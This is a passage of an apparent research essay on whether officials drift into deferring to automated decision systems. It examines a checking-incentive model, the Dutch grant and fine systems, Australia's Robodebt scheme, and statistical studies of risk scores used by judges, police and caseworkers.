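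A higher volume of cases raises c because each check takes time from other cases. It can also increase the number of errors even when accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

So far L has been the organization's loss. If the official bears only a tenth of it, a check that saves the organization 300 is worth 30 to her, and she stops checking while the organization would still want her to continue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

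An employer could pay for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as the system improves. In the example, a bonus for each correct decision would have to exceed 3,333 to make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 5 percent, and 16,667 at 1 percent. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, suggests that some organizations will rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures, while others will choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

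Yin and colleagues offer a cheaper remedy, which is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay people for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. This would keep people checking at a limited cost, but only if they can't tell planted errors from real ones.

### What people believe about the error rate

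An official acts on her estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. In the starting example, she finds an error in 3 of every 100 payments she checks. She has about a 30 percent chance of finding none in her first 40. If she concludes that the system is nearly always right, she stops checking and no longer gets the evidence that would correct her estimate. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which, for a similar reason, people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

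Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time such a mistake wastes when people can choose how long to check. In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value may save about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the extra missed errors leave them 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Someone who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes, so trusting a system too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much.

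Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let an error through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. This shows that the model can describe a decision-maker with explicitly stated costs, but not whether it describes people.

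### Adding blame

Officials also care about how others will judge them if something goes wrong. Suppose that an official has looked at a case and thinks the system is wrong with probability r. Let F be her punishment for following a wrong output and O her punishment for overriding a correct one. She will override if

r × F > (1 − r) × O.

If her superiors punish her equally for overriding a correct output and for following a wrong one, she overrides when she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If they punish a mistaken override four times as severely, she overrides only when she is more than 80 percent sure the system is wrong. If they punish following a wrong output four times as severely, she overrides when she thinks the chance of an error is above 20 percent. She then returns to her own judgement, even though the system is no worse than before. Blame can therefore cause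 either drift or reversion.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) considers a decision-maker who suffers more from a mistake when she has gone against a recommendation. She follows recommendations too often and makes too little use of her private information, and sometimes she would decide better with no recommendation. The risk of blame can also change quickly, for example around an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

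### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the catch rate q as fixed while nobody is checking, but people lose skills they don't use. Suppose the system's error rate improves to 1 percent, officials stop checking for several years, and the error rate then returns to 5 percent. They would start checking again if their catch rate were still 0.6, but not if it had fallen to 0.15, because a check would then prevent an expected loss of only 75. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, models this problem. In its model, a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they must handle a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skills. The paper estimates that share at more than nine in ten for radiology.

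People also don't fully control whether they check. Someone may decide to check every case and still become complacent. The formula represents such lapses only as a lower q.

Other decisions never reach the person doing the checking. A manager who has never seen a case may abolish the review step because a competitor has done so, even if the official would have found most checks worthwhile. A model of one official deciding whether checks are worthwhile cannot predict that. It also leaves out the vendor's influence. *Behavioural feasible set* uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organization that delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor sets. An official there can reject any recommendation, but neither she nor her employer can make the system offer one that the vendor has ruled out.

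### What should carry over to capable AI

The model's structure should apply to AI agents as well as to risk scores, as long as the people who supervise them still compare the effort of checking with what it might achieve. Its parameter values should not carry over, because an override rate from a job centre doesn't measure how often an agent will be wrong or how many of its errors an engineer will catch, and so cannot be used to predict how fast checking will decline.

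This weakens the lower-bound position, which assumes that every feature of capable AI increases drift. In this model, accuracy, persuasion and volume reduce checking, but higher stakes increase it, and blame can do either. Whether capable AI produces more drift than older systems depends on the sizes of these effects, which researchers have to measure in people who use capable AI.

Override counts alone are a poor way to test the model. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may not propose projects they expect their superior to reject, so she can have a great deal of influence without overruling anyone. An AI system that has learned what its reviewers reject could produce the same pattern. Researchers would do better to record how long people spend on a case and which evidence they open, and to compare decisions with an independent audit. The model makes four predictions that they could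 test this way:

1. People who hear that a system has become more accurate will check it less, even if its error rate has not changed.
2. Making errors easier to find will lead people to check more and miss fewer errors. Better accuracy alone will mainly reduce the time they spend checking.
3. If an AI system's arguments make people worse at catching its errors, they will later check less often too, as their checks turn up fewer problems.
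4. Changing which mistakes superiors punish will change how often people override the same system, and the effect will reverse if the old punishments return.

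## Case histories of rule-based decisions in government

The history of a single agency can show whether officials lost authority through habit or because someone took it from them, which a count of overrides cannot show. The fullest histories come from public bodies that make huge numbers of similar decisions by rule, such as decisions about grants, fines or benefit debts. These histories cover years or decades, and in some of them a court or a government reversed the change.

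### How Dutch officials lost their discretion

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines. At first, both relied on what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal with the public in person and have substantial freedom in what they grant or impose.

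Officials at the State Student Grants Department decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew most of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing. Their decisions could also be arbitrary. A woman might get less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw one student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

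The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, mainly to store records and print decisions. But to automate one step, it had to standardize the step before it. A standard decision letter required fixed categories of decision, and fixed categories required the same facts about every applicant. Growing numbers of applicants added to the pressure to standardize. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's result.

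A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail, and data-entry clerks replaced the officials. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a reorganization around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, so the clerks began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody looks at an individual case unless the applicant complains or objects.

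Traffic fines in the Netherlands changed much faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. That year, the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a shared computer system. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and the collection agency's computers issue a fixed fine. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to get a lower fine, but the new law did not permit this.

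Bovens and Zouridis describe both changes as "insidious", because politicians approved new rules and investments without explicitly debating where they were leading. The word suits the grants better than the fines. Over almost two decades, grant officials lost real authority while keeping formal responsibility, which is delegation drift. The 1986 law largely confirmed what had already happened. With the fines, a change in the law removed officials' judgement all at once.

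The grants case also shows that drift doesn't require complacency. Officials could have examined every file attentively and still lost their discretion, because each automated step left less room for judgement in the others. This mechanism depends partly on the limits of older computers. An AI system that can read a letter in the applicant's own words doesn't need fixed categories, so an agency could automate the decision without first standardizing the earlier steps. But the same ability could also make it feasible to automate laws that require officials to weigh competing interests, which Bovens and Zouridis note are much harder to automate than laws with an if-then structure.

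The change didn't necessarily make students worse off, since a computer that applies fixed rules doesn't assess who can sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

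### Where the discretion went

Discretion had moved from the officials to the people who built the systems. Before a programmer can turn a law into a decision tree, someone has to settle what its vague terms mean. Bovens and Zouridis found that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts were making these choices, which could affect every applicant at once. The student-grant software, for instance, used an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected.

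*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates the earlier account with studies of Dutch child benefit and income tax. Computers made 77 percent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Agencies had also linked their systems in chains. When a municipality registers a birth, the benefit agency's computer prepares an application for the parents, and the agency's decision prompts another agency's computer to prepare an application for an income-related supplement.

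An error can spread along such a chain, and agencies found it hard to remove. Most of the systems could not easily apply a correction to past decisions. If staff withdrew a decision that the software had stored as a code, they could not delete the code, only add a note that it was wrong.

Discretion had spread further among technical staff. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building suggests minor changes, and managers decide whether to adopt them. Data analysts look for patterns that indicate which tax returns to check. Zouridis and colleagues stress that ministers and top managers must still approve each proposal, so formal authority has not changed. But those managers may not know enough to refuse, a problem Aghion and Tirole raised about any superior with a better-informed subordinate.

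Some officials kept more discretion than this account suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in system-level bureaucracies could still interpret rules, but that managers could no longer see them doing it. An outsider who looked only at the software would overestimate how much authority front-line staff had lost.

The shift of authority from clerks to designers is also the part of this history that depends most on the system having fixed rules. A person chose each branch of the decision tree, so a court or parliament can in principle ask that person for reasons. The developers of a learned model choose its training data and goals, but they don't write the rule that decides a particular case. Authority that clerks lose to such a system may therefore not pass to anyone who can explain how it is used. Zouridis and colleagues don't analyze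 AI, except to predict that it will replace software engineers and data analysts in turn.

### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015 and ran it at full scale from September 2016. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the commission's overview.

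Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. But the tax office had only the total an employer reported for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits. Averaging works for people with steady salaries, but many benefit recipients have irregular work.

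The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but previously a mismatch only led an officer to open the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide exact payment details.

For three past financial years, Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews, about 14 times as many as officers had carried out for those years, and they wanted as little staff involvement as possible. The process worked as follows:

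1. The department sent a letter telling the person to explain the discrepancy online. It deliberately omitted the compliance division's telephone number.
2. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's total, the software averaged the income.
3. Where the averaged income exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the software calculated a debt, to which the department could add a 10 percent penalty.
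4. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or tax refunds, or passed it to debt collectors.

In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it had reason to expect that it would raise many debts against people who didn't respond. Some who did respond fared no better. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes a web page where clicking "Next" meant admitting the overpayment. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

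### Who approved it and who objected

Department officials devised the scheme in late 2014, under a government that had made savings a priority. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Minister for Social Services authorized further work on 20 February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March. The proposal before the committee did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

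Officials and ministers had many opportunities to stop.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not comply with the law | Officials omit averaging from the cabinet proposal |
| Early 2016 | Compliance officers tell managers that the scheme has serious problems | Managers dismiss the criticism |
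| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press reports wrong debts, and a national welfare council describes the errors to the minister | The department pauses the online system for improvements, then resumes |
| While the scheme runs | Tribunal members cancel debts because averaging cannot prove them | The department corrects those cases and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice states that averaging is not permissible | Officials leave the advice in draft and do not act on it |
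| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches a similar conclusion | The government abandons debts based solely on averaging |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have ended the scheme sooner. He examined it in early 2017 and reported that its rules matched the law. Ministers cited his report for years afterwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled him, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either official, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

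Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and their cases finally forced the government to act. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case. The second ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government promised to refund 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling 1.751 billion. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to begin.

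The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. It also called for a public record of important tribunal rulings and better ways for front-line staff to report problems.

### Was Robodebt drift?

Robodebt took judgement away from compliance officers by design rather than through gradual drift. Its planners intended to remove staff from the process because most of the expected savings depended on doing so. Ministers approved a plan for mass online reviews.

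The case does resemble drift in one respect, because the cabinet committee never knowingly approved averaging, and the rule therefore acquired more authority than the ministers as a group had decided to give it. But the officials who prepared the proposal knew what it involved. Some people concealed the decision from others, whereas in drift nobody makes the decision. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that two of the officials already had reservations in 2014 about advancing the plan before anyone had tested it with lawyers or outside groups, and that one felt time pressure to continue.

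Robodebt is poor evidence for the lower-bound position, because the officers closest to the cases noticed the errors and reported them but lacked the power to change anything. Managers measured success by gross savings, as Moynihan points out, and so had little reason to welcome reports that the debts were wrong. Better training in supervising automation would have helped little.

The case is more useful as evidence of how long the reversal took. The department went from a signed ministerial minute to full operation in about 19 months. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, yet the government took almost three more years to give up averaging. Courts eventually restored the older legal standard, as they did with the Polish profiles, which supports Jedlička's view that forecasts should include resistance. The department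 could also still find people to do the work, and brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries when the online system failed.

### What Dutch inspectors reported

Much research on street-level officials assumes that automated systems reduce their discretion, and that this changes how they treat people. De Boer and Raaphorst's *Automation and discretion* (2023) tested this assumption with survey and factual data on 549 Dutch inspectors. Automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. It also made their enforcement style more legalistic and, less predictably, more accommodating.

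If automation changed inspectors' style by reducing their discretion, then perceived discretion should account for at least part of the link between automation and style, an effect called mediation. De Boer and Raaphorst found no mediation and concluded that they had no empirical evidence that automation curtailed discretion.

Asking officials how free they feel may therefore be a misleading way to measure drift. An inspector may feel constrained by software and still adapt to the business in front of her, and a clerk may approve whatever appears on the screen while feeling entirely free. However, the study doesn't show that inspectors kept real authority, because it measured perceived discretion and enforcement style, not who determined the outcome of a case. Inspectors may also differ from officials who process forms. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claims to agencies that handle thousands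 of routine cases under detailed laws.

### The problem with choosing cases that failed

The main strength of a case history is that it records the order of events. In the Dutch grants department, officials were accepting the computer's results before the law made their role redundant, so the law cannot have started the practice. A survey taken in 1990 would not have shown this. The Robodebt documents likewise show that officials had legal advice against averaging before the cabinet committee met, which rules out the excuse that nobody knew of the legal problem.

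But investigators study cases such as Robodebt because something went badly wrong. Suppose 50 agencies adopt similar software and officials lose their authority in five of them. Histories of those five would read much the same if officials had lost it in all 50, so a manager can't use them to estimate how likely drift is in her own agency or how long it usually takes. In these cases, drift came with a single change of law in the fines system but took almost two decades in the grants department.

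The Dutch grant case also lacks a comparison group. Bovens and Zouridis describe how legislation, hierarchy and courts had been restricting officials' discretion throughout the twentieth century. Even without computers, grant officials might have lost some of their discretion to longer rulebooks and paper forms. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need a similar department that faced the same laws and the same growth in applications but automated later.

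In some less dramatic cases, officials kept or regained much of their discretion. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes welfare software in Ontario that displaced caseworkers as decision-makers. The caseworkers devised complicated workarounds and recovered much of their former discretion, which is a form of reversion. Ranerup, in *Digital Discretion*, cites a 2017 study by Busch of a Norwegian court, where technology did not unduly influence officials' discretion. The complexity of the cases and the caseworkers' skills helped limit its effect. These are also single cases, so they can't establish a rate, but they refute any claim that automation always takes authority from officials.

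Automated systems can also last for a long time without a scandal. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that Australia kept its tool for classifying jobseekers for nearly two decades after critics first pointed out its risks, with few fundamental changes, partly because it was cheap. Robodebt eventually caused a scandal, but bad systems that do smaller or less obvious harm may continue.

### Repeated errors and varied errors

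The reversal of Robodebt depended on the rigidity of its software. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of a system "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The same rule produced the same kind of error in many thousands of cases. Because people with wrong debts had similar stories, journalists and welfare groups could recognize a pattern within months of the full launch.

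A shared error is also easier to challenge in court. Once lawyers had shown that averaged income could not prove a debt, the same argument applied to everyone with a debt of that kind, and those people could sue together. The shared error made the remedy manageable too, because the government could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them without reassessing what each person had earned.

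Even under these favourable conditions, the legal challenge nearly failed. *The Automated Welfare State* calls Robodebt a "very rare exception" among attempts to control automated decisions through the courts. Tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of Robodebt debts. They ruled against the government more than 200 times, but first-level rulings were unpublished, so the government avoided publicity by not appealing. If the government had agreed to pay interest on the cancelled debt, officials could probably have ended the decisive court case in the way they had tried to end the earlier one.

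A learned system could make errors that have less in common. It might misread a payslip in one case, overlook a letter in another, and confuse two employers in a third. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases and makes such errors in 2 percent of them. An auditor who re-examines 500 randomly chosen cases should find about 10 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But the audit would not identify the other 1,990 or so people affected, and a court would have no single rule to strike down. To find them all, the agency would have to review every case.

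Learned systems can also make consistent errors. *The Automated Welfare State* cites a study of a Flemish machine-learning tool that predicts long-term unemployment. The tool was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly classify jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. Researchers can detect such a pattern from the predictions and outcomes for many people, but a jobseeker who knows only her own result cannot. Even a proven difference between groups does not show which people were misclassified.

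Some legal arguments would apply to everyone affected, whatever the errors were. A court might rule that an agency had no power to let an AI system make the decision, or that it had failed to give proper reasons. Investigators might also rerun old cases to see whether irrelevant facts changed the result, if the agency had kept the original data and the exact version of the system. That would be harder with an agent that had since learned from its users. A fixed system can also be hard to scrutinize. Even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the Dutch software that Zouridis and colleagues describe.

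Still, a learned system would probably be harder to challenge than Robodebt was. Robodebt's error was simple to state and took the same form in every case, which helped its victims, but they still waited years. The department kept averaging incomes by correcting individual cases without addressing why they were wrong. If a learned system's errors have no common cause, case-by-case correction may be the only remedy, and it helps only the people who complain.

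## Statistical studies of officials who use risk scores

Statistical studies, unlike histories of failed systems, can include every case a state's courts decided, whether or not anything went wrong, and a few follow the same courts for years. The most informative studies are of judges in Kentucky and Virginia. In both states, judges responded to a risk score when it was new but appeared to rely on it less later, which is the opposite of drift.

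### Kentucky's release default

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a judge decides on what terms that person can leave jail before trial. The judge can demand a money guarantee, known as bail, or release the defendant without it. Court staff calculate a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider this score. The law also recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, although a judge could depart from that default by giving a reason.

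Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state and found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. But the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Presumably many of the people who no longer had to post bail would otherwise have paid it and been released.

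The change in bail setting then faded. By the beginning of 2016, about four and a half years after the law took effect, more than half of the initial 13-percentage-point increase had disappeared. The American Constitution Society calculates that the median judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

The initial jump resulted from a legislature's vote, so it was not drift. It then partly reversed. Stevenson writes that judges returned to their previous habits, but the reversal alone doesn't show why. She also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. Judges may have noticed this and lost confidence in the default, or they may have stopped thinking about a law that was no longer new.

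### The same scores with a new recommendation

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Court staff already calculated the score before June 2011 and could report it to the judge by phone. They added up points for factors such as pending cases and earlier failures to appear, then gave the judge a risk level. The level was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 to 24.

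The law left this calculation unchanged. It added a recommendation to waive money bail at the low and moderate levels but made no recommendation at the high level. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason by phone, such as "flight risk".

Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants. Judges already had access to the risk level, so the increase suggests that recommendations affect decisions through more than the information they convey.

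She also compared defendants with 13 and 14 points, who have almost the same predicted risk but fall on different sides of the line. Before the law took effect, judges were 6.1 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the line than just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 13.7 percentage points. She therefore estimates that the recommendation increased waivers in borderline cases by 7.6 percentage points, an increase of almost half relative to the 16 percent rate for defendants just above the line.

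The law also made considering the score mandatory, so part of the effect may come from judges who began to hear the risk levels only then. Albright tested this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it. She infers that judges had already consulted the levels in about 81 percent of cases. Correcting for the other cases reduces her estimate for borderline cases from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

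Albright's explanation is that judges who waive bail risk a visible mistake, such as a violent rearrest, and face less blame for it if they can say that they followed the legislature's recommendation. The results are consistent with this, but Albright inferred the role of blame from the pattern of decisions and did not measure it. Her model considers only two possibilities, that a recommendation changes what judges predict or that it changes how much they suffer for a mistake. Judges might also have complied because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because following the default saved them from having to give a reason, and either motive would produce similar figures.

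The authority that judges temporarily gave up went to the legislature, not the algorithm. The legislature decided that every score below 14 should lead to a lenient recommendation, which covered 90 percent of cases. Albright notes that a threshold of 4 would have matched how often judges already waived money bail, so the same predictions could have supported a much harsher policy. Similarly, in the Dutch student-grant system, designers gained discretion that front-line officials had lost.

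Albright's data end in June 2013, so they do not show how long the recommendation continued to influence decisions. Stevenson found that the effect had weakened by 2016. Together, the two studies suggest that a default can quickly change what officials do without permanently changing how they prefer to decide.

### Virginia's diversion box

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent offenders in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor calculated the score from facts such as age, employment and criminal record. If the score fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation or another lighter sentence. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to make room in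 prisons for violent ones.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation with those who scored just above it. The two groups were very similar apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences measures the recommendation's influence. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges clearly considered the score, but they followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion.

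Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The difference at the cut-off was largest in the first period, which ended in mid-2004, and was smaller when they moved the window forward by a year. In most later periods, they could not statistically distinguish it from zero. In data that run to 2017, the share of low-risk offenders who received diversion also fell, from 45–50 percent in the earlier years to 35–40 percent in the later ones.

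Neither measure is conclusive. The comparison at the cut-off does not cover offenders whose scores were far below it, and the share receiving diversion could have fallen because judges became stricter with everyone. The state also raised the cut-off slightly in 2004 and revised the tool in 2013. But the two measures agree, and neither gives any sign that judges gradually came to defer to the score.

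Stevenson and Doleac suggest that reliance on the score may have declined because the attention drawn by training and novelty faded, or because judges tried the score and found that it didn't help them. If attention faded, new training could restore it for a while, however good the tool was. If the score wasn't useful, a capable AI system that gave judges better information might sustain or increase their reliance.

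The score gave judges much to disagree with. It added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more earlier terms of adult incarceration. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges continued to do so. Among offenders with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older offenders. Young offenders' likelihood of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

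This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of when a superior defers. Judges wanted something other than the lowest possible risk of reoffending, so they would still have had reasons to overrule a more accurate score. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38 percent of Virginia judges said they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge said of the tool, "I also don't go to psychics." In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac again conclude that judges' systematic departures from the recommendations suggest other objectives.

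Under Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and a low score left the recommendation unchanged. Yet after the state introduced the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with leniency because they could cite it as a second opinion if the public objected.

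Like Albright's results, this suggests that officials use a score as protection against blame. But they don't necessarily lose authority to it. If a judge already wanted to be lenient and the score makes her feel able to be, she has gained freedom from public opinion, even though a researcher who compared her sentence with the score would find that they agree.

### Officials who accept nearly every score

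Police in Spain use VioGén, a system run by the Interior Ministry, when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. It computes a risk score from a questionnaire, and the score affects how much police protection she receives. Officers are allowed to change the score, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they leave it unchanged 95 percent of the time, and argues that they are handing over their own agency to the system.

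Eticas took the figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, so it was eight years old when the audit appeared. People still cited the same percentage in 2024, but it is unclear whether anyone had counted again. If nobody had, there is only one measurement. Even two separate counts of 95 percent would show that reliance on the system was stable rather than growing. Spain also overhauled VioGén in 2025, so any count made since then would concern a different version.

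The audit reports the 95 percent figure both as the share of scores that remain unaltered and as the share of officers who choose not to alter the score. Suppose 100 officers handle 20 cases each and change 100 of the 2,000 scores, leaving 95 percent unaltered. Every officer might have changed one score, or five officers might have changed all of theirs while the other 95 changed none. Only the second case would mean that most officers never use their power to disagree.

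Clerks in Polish job centres accepted the profiling system's results even more often, overriding just under 1 in 100 according to early statistics. Yet many of the offices that used the system between 2014 and 2019 called it useless, so the clerks evidently accepted its profiles because of the pressures described earlier rather than because they thought highly of it.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a similar pattern in American immigration enforcement, where officers almost never overrode a risk tool's recommendation to detain someone. The article suggests that this may reflect the officers' lack of independence, and that an agency can use such recommendations to change policy with little transparency. If officers must in practice follow the tool's recommendations, whoever adjusts the tool is directing their decisions.

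| Setting | Who decides | Acceptance | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Judges | Median judge waived money bail for 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants | More than half of the initial effect gone by early 2016 |
| Virginia sentencing | Judges | Judges followed 44% of diversion recommendations | Diversion of low-risk offenders fell from 45–50% to 35–40% |
| VioGén in Spain | Police officers | About 95% of scores unaltered | No clear series |
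| Polish profiling | Job-centre clerks | Just over 99% of profiles unaltered | No series |

The highest acceptance rates therefore come from places where no one has measured well how acceptance changed over time, while the two studies that followed officials over time found that they reverted toward their earlier practices. The high rates for VioGén and the Polish profiles are not proof of drift, because drift would be a rise in acceptance over time.

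### Why a high acceptance rate is not drift

Drift is a change over time, so a single acceptance rate cannot show it. If the rate is already 99 percent at the start, overrides can hardly decline. In such an office, authority probably shifted to the system as soon as it was introduced, either because its designers intended this or because staff never felt free to use their discretion.

A rising acceptance rate does not by itself show that officials are deferring more to the system, because they may simply agree with it more often. The relevant measure is how often they accept a score when their own judgement would have been different. Consider a hypothetical office that accepts 95 of every 100 scores. If officials would have reached the same conclusion on their own in 90 cases, they gave way in 5 of the 10 disagreements, or 50%. If they would have reached the same conclusion in only 50 cases,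 they gave way in 45 of the 50 disagreements, or 90%.

For the same reason, the acceptance rate is an unreliable measure of drift over time. Suppose officials initially disagree with 30 scores in 100 and override 15. After the agency improves the system, they disagree with 10 and override 5. The acceptance rate has risen from 85 to 95 percent, although officials still defer to the score in half of their disagreements. Conversely, if a system becomes less accurate while staff gradually stop checking it, the acceptance rate may not change.

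Agreement is also hard to measure when officials help produce the score. A police officer who fills in a questionnaire has already made judgements about the case, so she may well agree with the result. She may even adjust an answer to get the score she wants, in which case no override is recorded. Stevenson and Doleac looked for such manipulation in Virginia, where it would probably have produced an unusual cluster of scores or a sudden change in offenders' characteristics at the cut-off. They found no evidence of it, but manipulation would be important to rule out in a system with 95 percent acceptance.

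Officials may accept a risk score without agreeing with it because they have too much work or because they fear blame, and the two causes call for different remedies. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers become less willing to question VioGén as their workload increases. If workload is the cause, hiring more staff should lead to more overrides. If the cause is fear of supervisors, as it partly was in Poland, extra time would do little unless managers also stopped expecting officials to justify overrides. An agency could test the two explanations by reducing caseloads in some offices and changing the rules on justification in others.

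### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. They see a risk score for the family as well as the caller's account and the county's records. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores, which allowed researchers to study how workers responded to real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with the scores the system should have shown.

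Workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Accepting every recommendation or overriding at random would not have produced this pattern, so they must have been using other information about the family.

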